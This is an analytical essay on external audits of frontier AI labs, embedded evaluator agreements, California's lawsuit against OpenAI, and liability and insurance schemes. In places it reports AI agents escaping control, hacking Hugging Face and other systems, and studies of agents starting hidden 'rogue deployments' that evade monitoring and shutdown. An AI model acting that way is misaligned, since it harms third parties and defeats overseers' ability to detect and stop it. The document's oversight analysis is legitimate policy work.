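METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had already examined four companies together in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

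METR measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. Its evidence of how agents behaved came from published accounts and from incidents that the companies reported to it privately. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

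Assessors had usually examined a single model around the time of its release. METR looked at how whole companies used AI internally and could repeat the exercise at regular intervals. The attack on Hugging Face two months later showed why this is useful, since most of the agents in the largest set of transcripts ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages covering all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. Keeping the individual reports private probably made the companies more forthcoming, because their rivals would not learn their weaknesses, but it also makes it harder for a regulator or a customer to tell which company had the weakest controls.

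### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Under the pledge, as quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access.

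Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

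METR's earlier terms were much weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or stop them from publishing it. It redacted nothing, and they made only small changes after its feedback. But a veto does damage even when a company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed, just as New Yorkers see only the bias audits employers chose to post.

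METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a better idea of what deep access can achieve. To estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the assessors.

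Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal central estimate was just below two, and that the company added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the company's estimate was to two.

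Readers of METR's assessment cannot check its reasoning for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information that might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Investors never see a company's ledgers either, but a financial auditor applies accounting rules that someone else wrote, and another body checks the auditor's work. METR applied its own methods to evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations, so not seeing the evidence is a bigger problem for its readers than for investors.

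### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings.

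NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part of the pilot, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

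| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What assessors may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
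| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publishing | None announced | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
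| What assessors may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything important | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and what difference this made |

OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. It is not paying Transluce, although it covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

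Under the limits on publishing, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed an alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that best explains how it makes decisions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

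Transluce's agreement has a larger gap, because its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. If these terms had governed the Hugging Face investigation, the public could have learned nothing about the research model behind most of the attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee could act on a serious finding, but outsiders could not know whether it had received one.

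METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though the company will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps a developer repair its training is badly placed to tell the public whether the training is good enough.

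*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that other researchers warned the limits could prevent a definite finding. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but also say plainly that they fall short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and its terms will be a better test of Altman's pledge than a first trial.

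### Assessors who serve at the company's pleasure

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, government officials who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Gyges rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who lived with or had dated someone at a client company would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

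Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end or decline to renew their arrangements with outside assessors without breaking any audit law. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

METR's work can still be useful to regulators and journalists, even though METR cannot compel anyone to act on its findings. METR made two unflattering disclosures about Anthropic, telling readers that the company had redacted most of its best evidence and that one of its public statements could have been more informative. If a finding were bad enough, however, a company might prefer to end the arrangement, and the published reports do not show what would happen then.

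### Auditing the company as well as its models

The most detailed proposal for replacing these private bargains with something more regular comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

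1. deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
2. unintended behaviour that harms users or third parties
3. theft of models or data
4. social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The list would cover the Grok images, the attack on Hugging Face and ChatGPT's sycophancy. It fits hiring tools less well, because the harm appears only across many employers and an auditor inside one AI company would see little of it.

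Brundage and colleagues include internal use because a model can do harm before its release, and management because risk also depends on computing hardware and on how a company makes decisions. An auditor who tests one component and declares the whole company safe commits what they call an abstraction error. An audit of OpenAI's released products in June 2026 could have been accurate and still missed both the research model and the staff's decision to let the test continue after an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

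Audits differ in how far outsiders can rely on them, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor does | How far outsiders can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Matches the best current practice, and supports conclusions mainly about those systems |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company | Supports broader conclusions about the company |
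| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Higher confidence, but not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does all of this thoroughly enough to detect serious deception by the company | Could rule out such deception, but not yet feasible |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Transluce's six-week pilot, which covers models and tests that OpenAI selected, looks closer to the first level. METR's access at Anthropic seems to partly meet the second.

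The levels matter because the chance that a company with a clean report is hiding a serious problem depends on how thorough the audit was. Suppose one company in ten is hiding such a problem. An audit that relies mostly on what companies say might catch a fifth of these companies, while one with direct access might catch four-fifths. If neither audit raises false alarms, a company that passes the weaker one still has about an 8% chance of hiding a problem, compared with about 2% for the stronger one. A customer who knew only that a company had passed would not know which figure applied.

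Several of the paper's 48 authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organisations that would gain work and influence if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look hard at who would check the auditors, though not to dismiss the proposal, since few other people have tried to assess a frontier developer from inside. The paper suggests that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Such a change was tested, along with several others, in Gujarat's factories.

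### Too few auditors and too little to audit against

METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. A full audit that had to answer ten such questions would take about six people a year, and auditing the twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit would take about 70 people a year. An accounting firm could hire that many people in a month, but AI auditors need much rarer skills, and several companies already list the same few organisations as outside assessors. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it consistently missed one kind of fault, both companies could pass with that fault, just as an applicant can be rejected by ten employers that use the same screening tool.

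Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting specialists form consortia, so that no organisation needs every skill. They accept that expanding auditing too fast could lower its quality. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a yearly audit might have examined one version while the public used four others. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress implies that the company recently made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Audits can also miss short warning periods. OpenAI's first known warning came in May, about six weeks before the agents escaped in July. If a yearly audit with eleven weeks of fieldwork had been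 scheduled independently of the warnings, it would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of overlapping with that period.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a periodic deep review. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would watch for changes in between. Reviews triggered by incidents depend on reporting, because auditors cannot investigate a near miss they never hear about. The automated checks would give an outsider a permanent connection to the company's systems, which companies will probably resist.

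Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful system might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on an alignment benchmark, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop proper standards, and she distrusts a system in which everyone must rely on judgements they cannot inspect.

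Her argument is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against an audit that checks plain facts about a company. An auditor does not need a theory of loss of control to find out whether monitoring software covered every test, whether staff ran the tests they had promised, or who read an alarm and what they did next. OpenAI had not applied its product monitoring to the research in which agents attacked Hugging Face, and an auditor could have discovered this from the company's records. For the harder questions, Cotra's demand for evidence conflicts with confidentiality. The redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much the public can lose when protecting commercial secrets takes priority.

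Deep access creates security risks too, because every assessor's computer is another place from which secrets can leak. METR has had two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

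The risk of leaks is manageable for most audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read. Anthropic and OpenAI already supply the equipment their assessors use. This makes leaks less likely, but a company intent on hiding something could use its control of the machines to watch where assessors looked. An AI-written summary has a similar weakness if the company runs the AI system. These precautions suit an assessor mainly worried about spies better than one who distrusts the company.

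### From invitation to legal duty

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The most important change from these arrangements is that a developer will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by withdrawing an assessor's invitation. The audits will also allow comparisons from year to year, which separate pilots with different scopes cannot.

A compulsory audit can still be weak if it checks only whether a company has kept its own promises. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks and found a median of 18%. A company could fully follow a framework with that score without doing most of what the researchers thought it should. Checking only promises may even encourage vaguer ones, because an auditor can catch a company that said it "will" give outsiders access and did not, but not one that said it "may". Checking promises is still useful because it would show whether companies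 follow their published frameworks. But audits also need an outside standard. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

The audit also needs consequences that a large company will notice. Such a company could easily pay a fine like Illinois's $1 million for a first missed incident report to avoid an audit that might delay a major release. Customers and other regulators may exert stronger pressure, provided that enough of the audit result is public for them to use.

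California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, directed the state's attorney general to designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, and developers that earned it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. This avoids requiring audits before there are enough auditors, but it gives developers with the most to hide little reason to take part. Certifiers would also have a motive to be lenient, since developers would prefer the one with the easiest requirements. The scheme would work only if the attorney general removed designations from lax certifiers.

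In its original form, AB 1405, also from 2025, required AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out certain audits, and gave the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The bill did not oblige AI companies to undergo an audit. A register would make it easier to trace an auditor who had approved a faulty system elsewhere, but it would not show that an auditor was competent or honest. Gujarat's auditors all held state certificates, yet they filed false readings.

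Somebody must also write the standards and revise them as AI changes. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2024) argues that issuing further fixed standards could do harm, because organisations would face more and more inconsistent rules, which many would ignore and which would soon be out of date. It proposes an independent board to keep both the standards and auditing methods current. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

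The closest thing to a common standard so far is AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions for assessors published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its OpenAI pilot. This should help readers compare one assessor's access with another's, but AEF-1 does not define how safe a model has to be. A standards board could begin with similarly modest rules on keeping records, monitoring every internal test and following up alarms, where Cotra's doubts about the science matter least. It would struggle most to find members who understand frontier AI and do not depend on the companies for their careers. A board drawn mostly from the industry might make current practice the standard, but one with no industry members might write rules that nobody could apply.

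The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, regards outside assessment as a complement to companies' own safety work. The cases support this view where speed matters, since only OpenAI's own staff could have replaced the sycophantic model overnight or stopped the July test in time. But Transluce, which depends on OpenAI's cooperation for its pilot, adds that embedded assessments also cannot replace other kinds of public oversight. An assessor can tell a company's board that a risk exists, but the board may accept the finding and still decide against reducing the risk if doing so costs the company more than it saves, as with the $4 million precaution.

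## Lawsuits and compulsory insurance for AI harms

An outside assessor can only advise a company, but a court can order it to change and make it pay. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to do both to OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has told the state's investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also makes the externality argument that governments,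 businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

### What California must prove

One of the suit's two claims is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal idea once used mainly against blocked roads and foul-smelling workshops. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. The state must also show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the interference.

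The July attack mainly harmed one company, so the state relies on a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet. A court would have to accept that this danger itself interferes with a public right. In California's best-known precedent, Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and in 2014 a judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint from homes. An appeal court later narrowed the order but still held the companies responsible, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June could help the state prove similar knowledge. But the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has since repaired its test environment and that nothing remains for a court to have removed.

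The deception claim looks easier to prove. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to show that the company intended this or that anyone lost money. OpenAI has admitted that it did not apply its product monitoring to the research behind the attack, so much of the case will depend on what it had promised.

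The state wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and return any money or property it improperly obtained. Each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, could also have to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The combined maximum would be $400,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had each read a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

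Surrendering profits may cost OpenAI little, because it never sold the research model that powered most of the agents. The suit also might not compensate Hugging Face. Restitution returns what a defendant took, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. The court-ordered changes are likely to matter most, because they could cover OpenAI's future tests.

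### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its willingness to work with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

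The reply is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems. But courts do not let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The reply also does not address the alarms that OpenAI's staff missed or the statements that OpenAI made to the public.

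Another suit avoids the complaint about singling out OpenAI by naming five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Four non-profit organisations filed it in November under the same Unfair Competition Law, seeking court orders but no money, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the state, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. A Hawaii resident named Hunt met a similar obstacle after asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company took safety measures. In September 2025 the court ruled that Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, but allowed Hunt to revise most of the claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Suits by attorneys general are useful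 against compounding risk because they can address a danger spread so widely that no individual has a strong enough stake to sue.

California's case has barely begun. Bonta was explaining it in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. The lead paint companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the first complaint, and California's case would end in 2045 if it took as long.

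### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell used four considerations to compare liability, which relies on the threat of damages to make people careful, with safety rules that a government sets in advance. Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than a regulator, because the company can then choose the best precaution. It works badly when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a suit because victims cannot identify it, prove their case or afford a lawyer. Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt, whereas a regulator must also check companies that would never have harmed anyone.

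The table applies these four considerations to a robotaxi crash, a hiring tool and the earlier example of a fault shared by 1,000 deployments.

| | Robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants | Shared fault causes $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk best? | The operator | The vendor, if it studies results across employers | The developer, if customers report failures |
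| Can the company pay? | Usually | Usually, unless very many applicants win | Often not |
| Will the victims sue? | Probably, since they can identify the car | Rarely, since they do not know why they failed | Some will, if they can trace the fault |
| What does a lawsuit cost? | Little compared with a serious injury | Much compared with one lost job | A great deal, but only if the failure happens |

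Liability works best for the robotaxi. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver assistance system and awarded more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The woman who died had been standing beside a parked car. Liability works much less well for the hiring tool, which helps explain why Derek Mobley sued Workday only after a hundred rejections.

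Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit can push companies to go beyond it when they know of a danger the regulator has missed. His argument counts against treating a safety permit as complete protection from lawsuits, since that would remove a company's reason to act on dangers that only it knows about.

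### The company that cannot pay

The company in the shared-fault example had $100 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so it faced an expected cost of $1 million for an expected harm of $10 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A precaution that halved the chance of failure would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company would not pay more than that for it. Tougher penalties would not help, because the company would still lose only its $100 million if a court doubled the award to $2 billion.

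A company can lose no more than its assets, so one with $100 million that causes $1 billion of harm bears at most one-tenth of the loss. This fraction shrinks as the possible harm grows, so liability deters least when the harm would be greatest. Frontier developers have much more than $100 million, but they could also cause much more than $1 billion of harm, and many smaller businesses build agents on their models.

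Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Suppose the law made the company buy $1 billion of cover. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $10 million a year. If the insurer cut this to $5 million for a company that took the precaution, the company would spend up to $5 million on it, which is what the precaution is worth to society as a whole.

This depends on the insurer being able to see whether the company has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it will charge $10 million either way, and the company will save nothing by being careful. That is worse for safety than no insurance, under which the company would have saved $500,000 by taking the precaution. Compulsory cover guarantees that victims get paid, but it makes accidents less likely only if someone can inspect what the insurer is covering.

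Fuel tanks offer some evidence that insurance can reduce harm. Many US states once ran funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground tanks at petrol stations and charged careful and careless owners much the same. Michigan ended its fund, leaving owners to buy private insurance that cost more for leak-prone tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. However, an insurer can learn a lot about a tank from its age, its material and the records of thousands of past leaks, and has no comparable information about an AI agent.

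Even so, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that insurers have commercial reasons to act as private regulators, because safer customers cost them less and lower premiums attract more business. Car insurers, for instance, use safety training and devices that monitor driving. An AI insurer could similarly require a developer to monitor every internal test.

### How nuclear operators insure one another

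In the 1950s, US utilities would not build nuclear power stations without protection from the cost of a major accident, which would be too large for one company to bear. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The current scheme works in four steps.

1. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer.
2. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor they run. They pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year.
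3. With about 95 reactors, these contributions would raise roughly $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% for claims and legal costs brings the two layers together to slightly more than $16 billion.
4. The industry's liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider what else victims need and how to pay for it, but has not guaranteed the money.

After an accident that regulators classify as extraordinary, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Operators have never had to pay the contributions in the second step. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at a US commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million.

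The effect on safety is less obvious. Suppose ten AI companies each have a separate 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm in a given year. Each buys $100 million of cover, and after an accident all ten contribute $90 million, so the victims receive the full $1 billion. If one company halves its risk, it prevents $5 million of expected harm. It saves $500,000 on its premium, provided the insurer notices, and $450,000 in expected contributions. The other nine companies save $4.05 million between them. The shared contributions therefore almost double the company's own incentive, from $500,000 to $950,000, but most of the benefit goes to its competitors.

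Those competitors therefore have a strong reason to insist on the precaution. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and rates them. They did this partly because they shared liability, and partly because another accident could have turned the public and regulators against every reactor in the country. AI companies would also need a way to inspect their rivals without learning their secrets, perhaps by using the same outside auditors.

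AI is harder to insure than nuclear power in other respects. Reactors in different states rarely fail together, while models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If one type of fault affected all ten companies in the same year, they would owe $10 billion and could raise about $2 billion at most. There are also few frontier developers, so raising $15 billion after an accident would mean five of them paying $3 billion each.

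### Versions for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to AI. Frontier developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and would have to insure against that liability. Victims would claim only against the developer, not its suppliers or customers, so they would not have to argue over who was responsible. The scheme would also apply to events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, so a near miss could have financial consequences.

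Trout's second proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is for the government to cover losses too large for any private insurer to cover and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in a Georgia State University law review, also cites Price-Anderson to argue for government support, mainly to ensure that victims are compensated. A government that covers catastrophes without charging developers for the risk would compensate victims but give developers little reason to be careful.

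Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or destroys the courts themselves. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that juries charge companies for that risk earlier, when a similar failure does less harm and the company can still pay. Juries would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm itself.

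Suppose a product has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which its maker could never pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. The product also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million. If punitive damages after the smaller accident were $1 billion, the company would expect to pay an extra $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems, so that they could pay damages.

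The Hugging Face attack resembles the cases Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but pointed to a greater danger. But his proposal would be difficult to apply to it. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. US courts generally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that awards more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. In the example, the ratio is 100 to one. Companies might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one, which is why Weil would tie the damages to precautions that reduce both.

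Investors could also carry some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* considers catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn interest on these bonds but lose some or all of the money they put up if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded more interest from one developer than from another, the difference would show the public which developer they thought was more dangerous. But the contract would have to define the disaster precisely, and California's incident law showed how easily a definition can leave out an event that matters.

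### Insurers back away

In 2026, many insurers were trying to cover less AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 companies asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies, and that regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

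Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described three standard exclusions for generative AI that any insurer can adopt. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at the data company Verisk, argued that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. In July, nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. By October, John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, was warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

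Allen traces insurers' retreat partly to the risk that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also cannot easily check how a customer uses AI, so the customers most eager to buy cover may be the riskiest. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. False statements by AI systems have led to a loss of a few hundred dollars, when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, and to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

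Even the leading developers cannot buy as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million in coverage. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

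A small market for specialised policies is also growing. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before offering cover. In November the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Allen puts the upper limits of specialised policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer that needed $1 billion of cover would have to combine at least 20 of the largest policies, and all the insurers could face the same claim at once.

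A law that required $1 billion of cover tomorrow might therefore amount to a ban, even for careful companies. A government could start by requiring as much cover as insurers are willing to sell, and raise the requirement as they gain experience. It could also share the largest losses. After insurers withdrew terrorism cover, Congress arranged in 2002 for the government to pay part of their losses from major attacks, and Allen suggests copying this arrangement. He also wants better sharing of data on incidents and a federal scheme that recognises companies with good AI governance.

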